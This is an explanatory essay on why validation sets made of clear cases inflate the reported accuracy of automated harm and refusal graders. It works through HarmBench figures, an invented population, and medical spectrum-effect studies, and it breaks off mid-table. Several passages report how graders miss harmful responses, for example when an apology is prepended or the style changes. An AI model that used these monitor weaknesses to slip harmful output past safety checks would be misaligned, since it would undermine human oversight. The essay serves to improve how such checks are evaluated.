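# How the selection of validation items inflates the apparent accuracy of automated safety graders

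## How automated safety graders are checked against human labels

An automated safety grader is a program that reads an AI model's response and labels it. Harm graders decide whether the response is harmful, and refusal graders decide whether the model declined the request. Some graders are classifiers, which are language models that developers fine-tuned on labelled examples for this one task. Others are general chat models that follow a written grading instruction. Developers and academic researchers use graders to measure how safe a model is. They trust a grader because someone has already compared its labels with human labels on the same batch of responses and found that the two agreed on, say, 93% of it.

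That percentage depends on both the grader and the responses chosen for the batch, and the choice of responses usually makes the grader look more accurate than it is. Medical researchers have studied the same problem in diagnostic tests for about fifty years, and much of what they learned applies to safety graders.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used a commercial grader named Jev to judge whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society, and separately whether it declines or deflects the request. Jev returns a probability for each question, and a threshold turns the probability into a yes or a no. A yes is called a flag, which means "harmful" from a harm grader and "refused" from a refusal grader. Both questions matter, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect harm score but be useless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System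 Card* (2026) accordingly gives a "safe completion rate", the share of responses that the company's policies allow, and covers how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for graders: offline benchmarks, automated red-teaming (machine-run attempts to elicit harmful output) and live filters on deployed systems. Benchmarks and red-teaming studies usually report the attack success rate. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of 510 harmful requests, defines this as the share of attempts for which a classifier returns 1 (flagged) rather than 0. The published rate therefore includes the grader's mistakes.

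People could do this job better, but there are too many responses to grade. Each training run in the Jev study produced 76,800. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, sent 631 prompts to 32 models and had about 20,000 responses to sort into refusals and answers. At that scale, they ruled out even paying for a call to the model GPT-4o for each response. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, describes human evaluation as the gold standard but "short of scalability and efficiency". Six of its authors labeled 7,040 responses by hand, but the main results, for 56 models on 440 requests each, needed more than 24,000 verdicts.

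### Drawing the sample

People label a small share of the responses, and the grader labels the rest. The human label on a response is its reference label. The responses with reference labels make up the validation set, and all the responses the grader will be used on make up the target population.

The simplest way to build a validation set is to sample at random from the target population. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) did this with 100 of 10,500 responses. One annotator labelled them without seeing the automated labels, which matters because seeing a grader's label tends to bias a person towards it. The human and automated labels matched on 93 of the 100 responses.

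Harm is rare, so a random sample contains few harmful responses. The annotator found 15 in that sample, and the grader had flagged 14 of them. That is a catch rate of 93%, but with only 15 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 99%, a range that includes both excellent and rather poor graders. Researchers who want more harmful items for the same labelling budget have to select for them, and the obvious way is to use the grader's own verdicts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sampled 100 responses that its grader had classified as unsafe and 100 that it had classified as safe. Two of the authors labelled all 200 without seeing the grader's verdicts, and their labels matched the grader's in 93% of cases. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the grader had classified a response as safe and the human label was unsafe.

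Mazeika and colleagues similarly used their own classifier to pick positive and negative examples for a validation set of about 600 responses. They then tuned instructions for GPT-4 until it did well on that set, and trained the final classifier on GPT-4's labels. That classifier agreed with the human labels on 93.2% of the set.

Three graders can each have 93% agreement with human labels when one is checked on a random sample, another on a sample split by the grader's verdicts, and the third on a set its developers also used as a target. A reader can't tell from the percentage which kind of set was used.

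### One table and the measures that come from it

An agreement figure also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the grader makes. Those appear in a two-by-two table of the grader's verdicts against the human labels, and a good one is available for the HarmBench classifier. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took 596 responses from the HarmBench validation set, each labeled by three annotators, and used the majority label as the reference. Gao published rates, not counts. The classifier was right on 83.5% of the responses it flagged, it flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses, and it was right on 90.1% of all responses.

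Those three rates are enough to rebuild the counts. If *H* is the number of harmful responses, the classifier caught 0.974*H* of them and missed 0.026*H*. For every correct flag there were 0.165/0.835, or 0.198, false ones, which makes about 0.192*H* false flags. The misses and false flags add up to about 0.218*H*. An accuracy of 90.1% on 596 responses means 59 errors, so *H* is about 270.

| | Harmful (human majority) | Safe (human majority) | Total |
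|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 263 | 52 | 315 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 274 | 281 |
| Total | 270 | 326 | 596 |

All the standard measures come out of these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of harmful responses that the grader flags | 263/270 = 97.4% |
| Specificity | Share of safe responses that it leaves unflagged | 274/326 = 84.0% |
| Precision | Share of flagged responses that are harmful | 263/315 = 83.5% |
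| Accuracy | Share of all responses on which it is right | 537/596 = 90.1% |
| Prevalence | Share of all responses that are harmful | 270/596 = 45.3% |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.80 |

Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the first table, so adding more safe responses of the same kind changes neither. Precision and accuracy combine the columns, so they change with the share of harmful responses. The problem is worst for accuracy. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, decline to discuss it because a test that always comes back negative is 99.9% accurate for a disease with a prevalence of 0.1%.

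Youden's J and Cohen's kappa are two attempts to stop a lazy grader from looking good. J is zero for any grader that flags harmful and safe responses equally often, whether it flags all of them or none or tosses a coin, and it is 1 for a perfect grader. Kappa starts from the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub>, which is the accuracy, and subtracts the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> that two labellers would reach by luck if each kept their own rate of saying "harmful":

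κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

In the table, the classifier flags 52.9% of responses and the humans find 45.3% harmful. Two labellers working independently at those rates would both say "harmful" on 0.529 × 0.453, or 23.9%, of responses and both say "safe" on 0.471 × 0.547, or 25.8%. These sum to *p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.497, so kappa is (0.901 − 0.497)/0.503 = 0.80. Kappa still depends on the make-up of the set, since *p*<sub>e</sub> depends on the prevalence of harmful responses.

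Researchers often judge a grader's kappa by comparing it with the kappa between two people. Quan and colleagues did so for refusal graders on 200 responses spread over their 32 models. Their two annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 with each other. A grader from the SORRY-Bench project reached 0.80 against the consensus of the two, and the paper treats this as a close match. The comparison is a little generous. The annotators disagreed on 9.5% of responses and settled each case by discussion, so if each settlement sided with one of them, an average annotator departed from the consensus on just under 5%. The grader departed from it on 10%. (Searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" did far worse: it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly those in indirect language.)

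### Four graders on the same 596 responses

Gao used three general chat models to grade the same responses, giving each model a short instruction to decide whether the response complied with the harmful request. The first three columns below are Gao's figures. The last two are calculated from them using the same reconstruction.

| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Specificity | Share flagged |
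|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 84.0% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 87.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% | 99.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57.1% | 99.4% | 3.0% |

The last column shows the attack success rate a paper would report if it used each grader. The rate according to the human majority is 45.3%. On the same text, the classifier gives a higher rate, and the three chat models give rates 9 to 42 percentage points lower.

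The bottom row shows that precision alone is a poor measure of a grader. Qwen2.5-3B raised 18 flags, of which 16 were correct, but it missed 254 harmful responses. Its accuracy is 57.1%, barely above the 54.7% that a program would score by never flagging anything, and its J is 0.05.

The chat models' results do not generalise very far, because the models are small, open and by now old, Gao did not tune the instruction, and there is only one dataset. The classifier's 90.1% is lower than the 93.2% its developers reported on nominally the same validation set, a difference of about 18 errors. Gao ran a compressed version of the classifier whose verdicts differed from the stored ones on 1.3% of items, or about 8, so compression can explain less than half of the gap. The rest may come from how the two papers combined the human labels, but Gao does not discuss it.

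Stronger graders can also make lopsided errors. When Lee and colleagues checked Jev on WildGuardTest, another public set with human labels, it passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses with high confidence and never confidently flagged a harmless one. They also tested other language models, including frontier models, on ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed during training runs, and none caught more than one. Checking one grader against another may therefore show excellent agreement on items that both get wrong.

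### A population where the right answers are known

In real validation studies, nobody knows the grader's true error rates on the target population, so nobody can say how far off a given estimate is. Using an invented population avoids this problem. Suppose a grader has to grade 10,000 responses, some easy and some hard, and every response has a correct reference label.

| Kind of response | Number | Share flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
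|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 400 | 98% | 392 | 8 |
| Borderline harmful | 600 | 60% | 360 | 240 |
| Borderline safe | 1,500 | 20% | 300 | 1,200 |
| Clearly safe | 7,500 | 1% | 75 | 7,425 |

A clearly harmful response might be a complete, usable answer to a dangerous request, while a borderline one might be a vague answer with a few useful details under a long disclaimer. The grader is nearly perfect on the clear cases and mediocre on the borderline ones, which is a reasonable guess at how most graders behave.

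The grader catches 752 of the 1,000 harmful responses, so its sensitivity is 75.2%. It leaves 8,625 of the 9,000 safe ones unflagged, so its specificity is 95.8%. Of its 1,127 flags, 752 are correct, so its precision is 66.7%. Its accuracy is 93.8%, kappa is 0.67 and J is 0.71. These are the true figures, and a useful validation set drawn from this population should give results close to them.

The accuracy of 93.8% is similar to the three real figures of 93% above, yet this grader misses a quarter of all harm, and a third of its flags are wrong. A program that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate. The grader's estimate of the harm rate, 11.3%, is close to the true 10% only because the 375 false flags more than offset the 248 misses. This is a coincidence that would not hold if the grader were used on a model with a different harm rate.

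The sensitivity of this grader is an average over two kinds of harmful response, weighted by how common each kind is:

0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 60% = 75.2%

The specificity is the same sort of average over the safe responses. Both rates change when the weights change, even if the grader stays the same. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, and it means that sensitivity and specificity, despite their advantages over accuracy, describe a grader together with a set of responses. Eiras and colleagues found a similar effect when only the style of the responses changed, which could raise the share of harmful responses that a grader missed by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset.

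### The medical vocabulary, and where it fits badly

To evaluate a diagnostic test, researchers examine the same patients with both the new test, called the index test, and the best available method of establishing who has the disease, called the gold standard or reference standard. Checking a safety grader works almost the same way, with the grader as the index test and human labels as the reference standard.

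| Diagnostic testing | Safety grading |
|---|---|
| Patient | Response |
| Disease | Harm (or refusal, for a refusal grader) |
| Index test | Grader |
| Positive result | Flag |
| Reference standard | Reference label |
| Positive predictive value | Precision |
| Patient spectrum, from mild to severe disease and from healthy people to those with similar complaints | Mix of clear and borderline responses |
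| Patients in ordinary practice | Target population |

AI researchers have begun to borrow these terms. The reporting checklist in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, lists its automated grader as the index test and the majority view of three physicians as the reference standard. The physicians did not know which model had written a response or how the grader had rated it.

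Medical terms for sampling also apply to graders. Kohn and colleagues distinguish cross-sectional studies, which take patients as they come, from case–control studies, which recruit the sick and the healthy separately. A case–control study can measure sensitivity and specificity, but the investigators choose its prevalence, so its precision means little outside the study. The random draw of 100 responses was cross-sectional. Researchers can also sample by test result, as with the 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses. A related but more troublesome design is partial verification, in which the test result determines who gets the reference standard at all.

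The analogy is weak in two places. The first is that harm is partly a matter of definition. Medicine's reference standards are also imperfect, but whether an elbow is fractured doesn't depend on the study protocol, whereas whether a response is harmful can. Under the HarmBench criteria, a clear attempt at the harmful task counts as a success even if, for example, the model's code contains errors. *SORRY-Bench* counts a response as fulfilling the request only if it has substantial content that directly assists with it, and treats a list that looks like an answer but would not help as a refusal. A clear but useless attempt may well be positive under HarmBench and negative under *SORRY-Bench*.

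A grader's measured accuracy is lower when it follows different rules from the human labelers. The HarmBench classifier, which had 93.2% agreement on its own benchmark, reached a kappa of only 0.53 on the human labels of *SORRY-Bench*, where fine-tuned graders reached 0.81 to 0.84. Some of that shortfall must be real error and some a difference of opinion, and kappa does not distinguish the two. Graders differ among themselves in the same way. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer using retrieved documents, two popular harm graders, Llama Guard and WildGuard, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66. The other two pairings among its three graders had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48.

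Human annotators also disagree, mostly about items in the middle of the range. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators labelled responses as refusals or not, and each pair agreed on between 90% and 95% of them. Most of the disputed responses complied in part. Such responses may have no correct label for a better annotator to find, and a "borderline harmful" item in the invented population is harmful only because the example defines it that way.

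The second weak spot in the comparison with medicine favours the researcher. A physician cannot order surgery for a healthy-looking patient just to complete a dataset, and much of the medical literature on selection exists because the reference standard is painful, risky or expensive. Testing can't harm a model's response. Researchers can generate as many responses as they like, run the grader over every one, and have an annotator label an unflagged response for about the same price as a flagged one. They therefore mostly lack the justification that medical researchers often have for a skewed sample, except for the cost of finding rare harmful items.

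The people who build a test set choose its mix of cases. The prevalence of harm in a benchmark depends on who wrote the prompts and which models answered them, whereas a hospital has a prevalence of appendicitis whether or not anyone studies it. OpenAI built its production benchmarks around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

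## Validation sets made of clear cases

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many medical tests looked excellent when new but later disappointed the doctors who used them. They argued that this was partly because the early studies included people with too narrow a range of sickness and health. One of their two main examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance that bowel tumours release.

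The Montreal researchers who discovered CEA found it in 35 of 36 patients with colon or rectal cancer, but not in healthy people or patients with diseases of other organs. Gold and Goldenberg, in *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)*, recall that these first results came from patients with established cancer. Despite warnings, word spread that "the definitive test for bowel cancer was at hand". Larger studies then found false negatives, especially in early cancers, and false positives in people with other illnesses.

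One of the larger studies took place at the Cleveland Clinic, where LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*, got these results:

| Group | Positive for CEA | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer of the colon or rectum | 46 of 56 | 82% |
| Transmural colitis or ileitis | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Chronic mucosal colitis | 6 of 8 | 75% |
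| Diverticulitis | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Healthy people (including an earlier round of tests) | 3 of 57 | 5% |

The test has a specificity of about 95% when the comparison group is healthy people, but 26% when it is the 38 patients who had an inflamed bowel. Doctors are much more likely to consider cancer in these patients than in healthy people.

The Cleveland group had also modified the test, so the choice of patients can't explain every difference from Montreal. It does seem to explain the false positives, because the two laboratories tested 21 of the same blood samples and the Montreal laboratory got a positive result on all six from patients with colitis or ileitis. Colitis patients also varied in how ill they were. Another group had found CEA in only one of 41 colitis patients, and surgeons then discovered a cancer in that one. LeBel and colleagues point out that their own patients were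 extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of the other group's were outpatients. The evidence about missed cancers is less clear, because LeBel and colleagues saw no link between tumour stage and CEA level, while the other group did.

### Why errors gather near the cut-off

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain the mechanism. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors define diabetes, for example, as fasting blood sugar above 7.0 mmol/L. A test measures blood sugar with some error, so it will almost always classify someone whose true level is 12 correctly, but will often misclassify someone at 7.1.

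If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then a case whose true value lies a distance *d* from the cut-off gets the wrong verdict with probability

P(wrong) = Φ(−*d*/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to 50% right at the cut-off, 16% one standard deviation away, 2.3% at two and 0.1% at three. Nearly all the mistakes therefore happen in a narrow band.

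Harm in a model's response is also a matter of degree, even though the human label is a yes or a no. The invented population of 10,000 responses can be described in the same way. Under the bell-curve assumption, the clearly harmful responses, 98% of which the grader flags, are on average about two standard deviations above the cut-off. The borderline harmful ones, 60% of which it flags, are on average only a quarter of a standard deviation above it. The borderline safe responses average 0.8 standard deviations below the cut-off, and the clearly safe ones 2.3 below.

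Excluding harmful responses near the cut-off from a validation set raises a grader's measured sensitivity, and excluding borderline safe responses raises its measured specificity, even though the grader hasn't changed.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with a test that measures an underlying trait imperfectly. In one scenario the trait had a single hump, like height, so that many people were close to the cut-off. In the other it had two humps, one for the healthy and one for the sick, with few people in between. When 20% of people had the disease, the results were:

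| Population | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One hump, many people near the cut-off | 85% | 95% |
| Two humps, few people near the cut-off | 98% | 99% |

The prevalence is the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the population. Researchers can create the two-humped shape themselves by recruiting sick people from a hospital and healthy people from the community.

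The paper also describes an imaginary primary care doctor, Dr B, who is thinking of buying a test for bacterial infection and finds two reports on it. The first report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The second covered a cross-section of the general population, 10% of whom were infected, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of Dr B's patients with symptoms are infected, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first report's figures, but 50% of the time based on the second's, which is a poor basis for prescribing antibiotics.

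Errors come from lookalikes as well as from borderline severity. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that few markers are specific to one disease, so conditions that resemble the target produce false positives, as the inflamed bowels did with CEA. Harm graders can make the same error on the many harmless texts that share much of their vocabulary with harmful answers, such as a news report about a poisoning or a refusal that repeats the request in detail.

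### What the medical studies measured

In the simulation we know the true state of every case, but medical researchers wanted to know how much study design matters in practice. They worried most about the case–control study. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, also call it a two-gate design, because the sick and the healthy enter the study through separate gates. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, write that its patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and its controls the "healthiest of the healthy".

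Comparing designs across many different tests requires a single measure of accuracy, and researchers mostly use the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR). It is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds of a positive result among the healthy:

DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) is 1 for a useless test and has no upper limit. Suzuki (2006), in *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, recommends odds ratios for comparing tests because, unlike raw agreement and kappa, they do not depend on prevalence, as long as the mix of mild and severe cases stays the same. The relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR) is the DOR in studies with some design feature divided by the DOR in studies of the same test without it, so an RDOR above 1 means that the feature is associated with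 higher apparent accuracy.

In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) applied this to 184 studies covering 218 test evaluations. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) later applied it to 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows the value that sensitivity and specificity would both appear to have if both were really 80%.

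| Analysis | Design feature | RDOR (95% interval) | An 80% test would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lijmer and colleagues | Separate diseased and control groups | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 87% |
| Rutjes and colleagues | Severe cases and healthy controls | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 90% |
| Rutjes and colleagues | Other case–control designs | 1.1 (0.4–3.4) | 81% |
| Rutjes and colleagues | Patients not taken consecutively | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 83% |
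| Rutjes and colleagues | Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 74% |

The odds ratio exaggerates differences between high accuracies, so a threefold overestimate can correspond to a rise in accuracy from 80% to 87%. That is still enough to change which test a hospital buys.

The figure of 4.9 deserves little weight by itself. Only five of the 487 studies compared severe cases with healthy controls, and they came from two meta-analyses. The one on a test for a type of bacterial infection showed severe overestimation, and the one on an alcohol questionnaire showed much less. The interval runs from a modest underestimate to a very large overestimate. Lijmer's interval is narrower partly because that analysis did not let the effect of a design vary from one test to another. Rutjes and colleagues did, and they consider this more appropriate. Both the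 mechanism and the data give good support for the direction of the effect, but its typical size is uncertain and probably differs a lot between tests.

The figure of 1.1 for other case–control designs suggests that recruiting cases and controls separately may introduce little bias if neither group is extreme. It rests on 37 studies and also has a wide interval. The last row shows that selection can lower apparent accuracy too. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that when doctors decide whom to refer for a test, they leave out patients who obviously have the disease and those who obviously don't, so the study is left with the difficult cases.

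Not every test shows the effect. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* repeated its analysis without the four studies that had enrolled controls nobody suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and overall performance did not materially change. Five studies are not many, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%. A plausible explanation is that the test detects genetic material from the tuberculosis bacterium, which a patient with some other back problem shouldn't have, so replacing healthy controls with such patients would make little difference to specificity.

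The effect also appears in studies that took patients as they came. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which prevalence was significantly associated with sensitivity or specificity in about a third. On average, specificity fell by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with 6,909 studies, excluding case–control designs. It compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis with the lowest quarter. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds of catching a true case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the low-prevalence studies would have about 85% and 81% in the high-prevalence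 ones.

Prevalence cannot cause this directly, because sensitivity is measured only on the sick and specificity only on the healthy. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is a proxy for severity. A specialist clinic sees more disease than a family doctor does, and more advanced disease. The simulation with one hump gave the same pattern. As the whole hump moved upwards, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, each by up to 30 percentage points. A set of clear cases instead raises both figures, so there is no drop in one to suggest that the other is inflated.

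The practice continues after more than four decades of warnings. Of the 92 systematic reviews in Murad's sample, 14 discussed the spectrum effect. *Host blood protein biomarkers to screen for tuberculosis disease*, a review of possible new blood tests, found that 24 of 47 studies in adults used a case–control design. Pavlou and colleagues write that developers of AI systems for radiology still typically begin with case–control studies, because these studies are convenient and make it easier to establish who has the disease.

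### One grader on six validation sets

The invented grader shows how large the effect could be in safety grading. Suppose its developers collect 200 clearly harmful responses and 200 clearly safe ones. On average the grader flags 196 of the harmful responses and 2 of the safe ones, which gives a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity of 99%, an accuracy of 98.5% and a kappa of 0.97. The same grader has a sensitivity of 75.2% and a kappa of 0.67 in the target population.

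The developers could replace some of the clear items with borderline ones. In the table below, every set except the target population is half harmful and half safe, and the first column gives the share of borderline items within each half.

| Borderline items in the set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 0.91 |
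| 25% | 88.5% | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 79.0% | 89.5% | 84.3% | 0.69 |
| All | 60.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 0.40 |
| Target population (60% of harmful items, 17% of safe ones) | 75.2% | 95.8% | 93.8% | 0.67 |

By the usual standards, these kappas range from near-perfect to mediocre, and a developer could truthfully report any of them. The set made entirely of borderline items makes the grader look worse than it is, and benchmarks built from cases that existing systems find hard risk doing the same. The set with 50% borderline items has almost the right kappa only because its sensitivity is too high and its specificity too low, and the two errors happen to offset each other.

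Collecting more clear items would not help. The 95% confidence interval for 196 flags out of 200 runs from about 95% to 99%, well above the true 75.2%. With 2,000 clear items, the interval would be narrower but still too high. A confidence interval accounts for random variation in sampling from the researchers' pool, but not for the error from leaving unclear cases out of that pool.

The DOR is about 4,850 on the clear cases and 70 in the target population, so the RDOR is also about 70. This is far higher than any RDOR in the medical studies, partly because the example removes every borderline item and partly because odds ratios grow quickly as error rates approach zero.

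A developer who believed the clear-case figures would be in Dr B's position. If 10% of responses are harmful, a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99% would mean that 92% of flags are right, but the actual share is 67%. The overestimate grows if the developer applies the same error rates to a new model whose responses are more often borderline.

A clear-case set also makes it hard to choose between graders. A second grader could do just as well as the original on the clear responses but catch 90% of the borderline harmful ones instead of 60%. The two would get the same score on the 400 clear items, but the second grader's sensitivity in the target population would be 93.2%, and it would miss 68 harmful responses instead of 248.

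### Where the cases in graders' validation sets come from

The grader studies described earlier did not set out to collect obvious cases. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation* used a random sample, which reproduces the population's mix of clear and borderline items. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, half the set came from responses the grader had flagged as unsafe and half from those it had labelled safe. In the invented population, this split would make the set harder than the population by raising the share of borderline items from 21% to about 37%, because so many of the flagged responses are borderline. Mazeika and colleagues also used a classifier to pick positive and negative examples for HarmBench, but the effect on the mix depends on whether they favoured examples that the classifier had labelled with high confidence.

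Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, built a set for a slightly different task, in which a grader decides which of two responses is safer. Specialist safety annotators wrote 576 prompts on misinformation, child sexual abuse material, self-harm, toxicity and sexually explicit content. Various models produced 4,606 responses, arranged in 2,303 pairs, and three people labelled each pair. Using many models helps to vary the responses, but the annotators wrote the prompts with safety in mind, and users may phrase things differently.

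A validation set can end up with almost only clear cases even though nobody planned it. A developer who needs harmful examples might write blatantly harmful requests and send them to a model with no safety training, which complies in full. For safe examples, the developer sends the same requests to a well-trained model, which refuses in one sentence. The set then contains blatant harm and plain refusals, with almost nothing in between. Developers can also produce such a set by discarding the items on which their annotators disagreed.

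Validation sets made of clear cases leave out partial compliance, which caused most of the annotators' disputes in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They also leave out responses that refuse and then help anyway, and harmless answers to alarming questions.

On a validation set of blatant harm and plain refusals, a grader can do very well by recognising the plain refusals, even if it can't identify harm. The search for stock phrases that did so badly in Quan and colleagues' sample would have made no mistakes if every refusal, and nothing else, had contained one of the phrases.

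### Style is part of the spectrum

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant make a similar point about apologies. If 80% of the safe responses in a human-labelled set include an apology, high agreement with the human labels can't show whether a grader detects safety or only apologies. Suppose 5% of the harmful responses also include one. A program that flagged every response without an apology would then have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. Its Youden's J would be zero on a set where apologies were equally common in harmful and safe responses.

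They tested whether real graders behave like this, using 11 models from five families. In one experiment, they copied a response, added an apology to the front of the copy, and asked the grader which version was safer. The apology said that the chatbot could not respond, but the full original response followed it, so the two were equally safe and the right answer was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts favouring the apologetic copy minus the share favouring the original. It was 97 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R favoured the original more often, at −49, and the larger Command R Plus showed almost no net preference, at −2.

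Graders are rarely asked to compare near-identical responses, and the effects were smaller in a more realistic experiment. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from two different models, then added the apology to every response from one of them. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader and by 13 with GPT-4o, but fell by 8 with Command R. It changed by about one point with Command R Plus and Mistral Large. The order of the two responses often had a larger effect, and swapping them shifted the results by up to 29 points. Making a response longer without changing its meaning had almost no effect, despite the common belief that graders favor long answers.

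These models date from 2023 and 2024, and choosing the safer of two responses is a different task from flagging one response as harmful, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current graders. A more lasting result is that the graders agreeing best with people were not reliably the ones that resisted such superficial changes. Agreement on a validation set can't show whether a grader relies on apologies if the apologies in that set are nearly always sincere.

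For graders that label single responses, the closest evidence comes from Eiras and colleagues, who found that a change of style raised the share of harmful responses missed by up to 24 percentage points. With a rise of that size, the invented grader would catch 512 of the 1,000 harmful responses instead of 752. A study that used this grader to compare two models might then report that one was much safer when it only wrote in a different style. Eiras and colleagues similarly warn that a low attack success rate under some graders can give a false sense of security.

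The content stays the same in these experiments, so severity can't explain the shifts. Medicine has parallels. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among patients with normal or slightly raised blood pressure, a positive result was 17 times as likely in those with the disease as in those without it. Among patients with higher blood pressure, it was 3.8 times as likely. Blood pressure isn't what the test is meant to detect, but a study that recruited only people with normal blood pressure would have made the test look far more accurate than it is for people with higher blood pressure. A validation set whose responses all come from one model has the same weakness, because those responses tend to share a style.

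### Bias or effect, and what an easy set is good for

Medical writers disagree about what to call this. Ransohoff and Feinstein discussed both the spectrum of patients and bias, but the term "spectrum bias" came later. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because tests naturally perform differently in different groups. Pavlou and colleagues give the further reason that an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group.

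"Effect" is a good name for the variation in a grader's sensitivity across kinds of responses, and "bias" is a good name for a claim that ignores this variation. The hypothetical grader catches 98% of clearly harmful responses, and a developer who says exactly that has made no error. The error comes when the developer calls 98% the grader's sensitivity and readers apply it to responses of every kind.

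There are also good reasons to test on easy items first. Rutjes and colleagues said in 2005 that spectrum effects may be an advantage in the early investigation of a new test. A test that can't tell the sickest patients from the healthiest doesn't need to be tried on the rest. Similarly, a developer could reject a bad grader with 50 clearly harmful responses and an afternoon of labelling. Clear items also have dependable human labels. On borderline items, some of a grader's apparent errors are really mistakes or differences of opinion among the annotators, so a set full of such items can make a grader look worse than it is. However, testing on clear cases can only show that a grader is bad, since a bad grader may also pass.

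Another reason for using a case-control design is that harm is rare. In *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) accepted that researchers should avoid the design after the first evaluation of a test, but they felt compelled to use it to study hearing screening at school entry because so few of the children had the condition. Developers of graders have the same problem. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten harmful ones, too few to estimate sensitivity well.

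Rutjes and colleagues advise that a case–control study used for an overall evaluation should closely mimic a cross-sectional study. This is fairly easy to do with graders, by taking the harmful and safe items from the same prompts and models and keeping borderline items at the rate at which they occur.

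## Dropping ambiguous items and re-reviewing only disagreements

A developer can draw responses in the right proportions and still lose the borderline ones after labelling, by discarding whatever the annotators disagree about.

Suppose annotators label all 10,000 responses in the invented population, and the developer discards every response they disagree on. If they disagree on 80% of the borderline responses and none of the clear ones, 8,320 responses remain. The grader's measured sensitivity rises from 75.2% to 89.2%, and its kappa rises from 0.67 to 0.82.

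| Borderline responses dropped | Responses lost | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.2% | 95.8% | 66.7% | 0.67 |
| Half | 1,050 | 81.7% | 97.3% | 71.8% | 0.74 |
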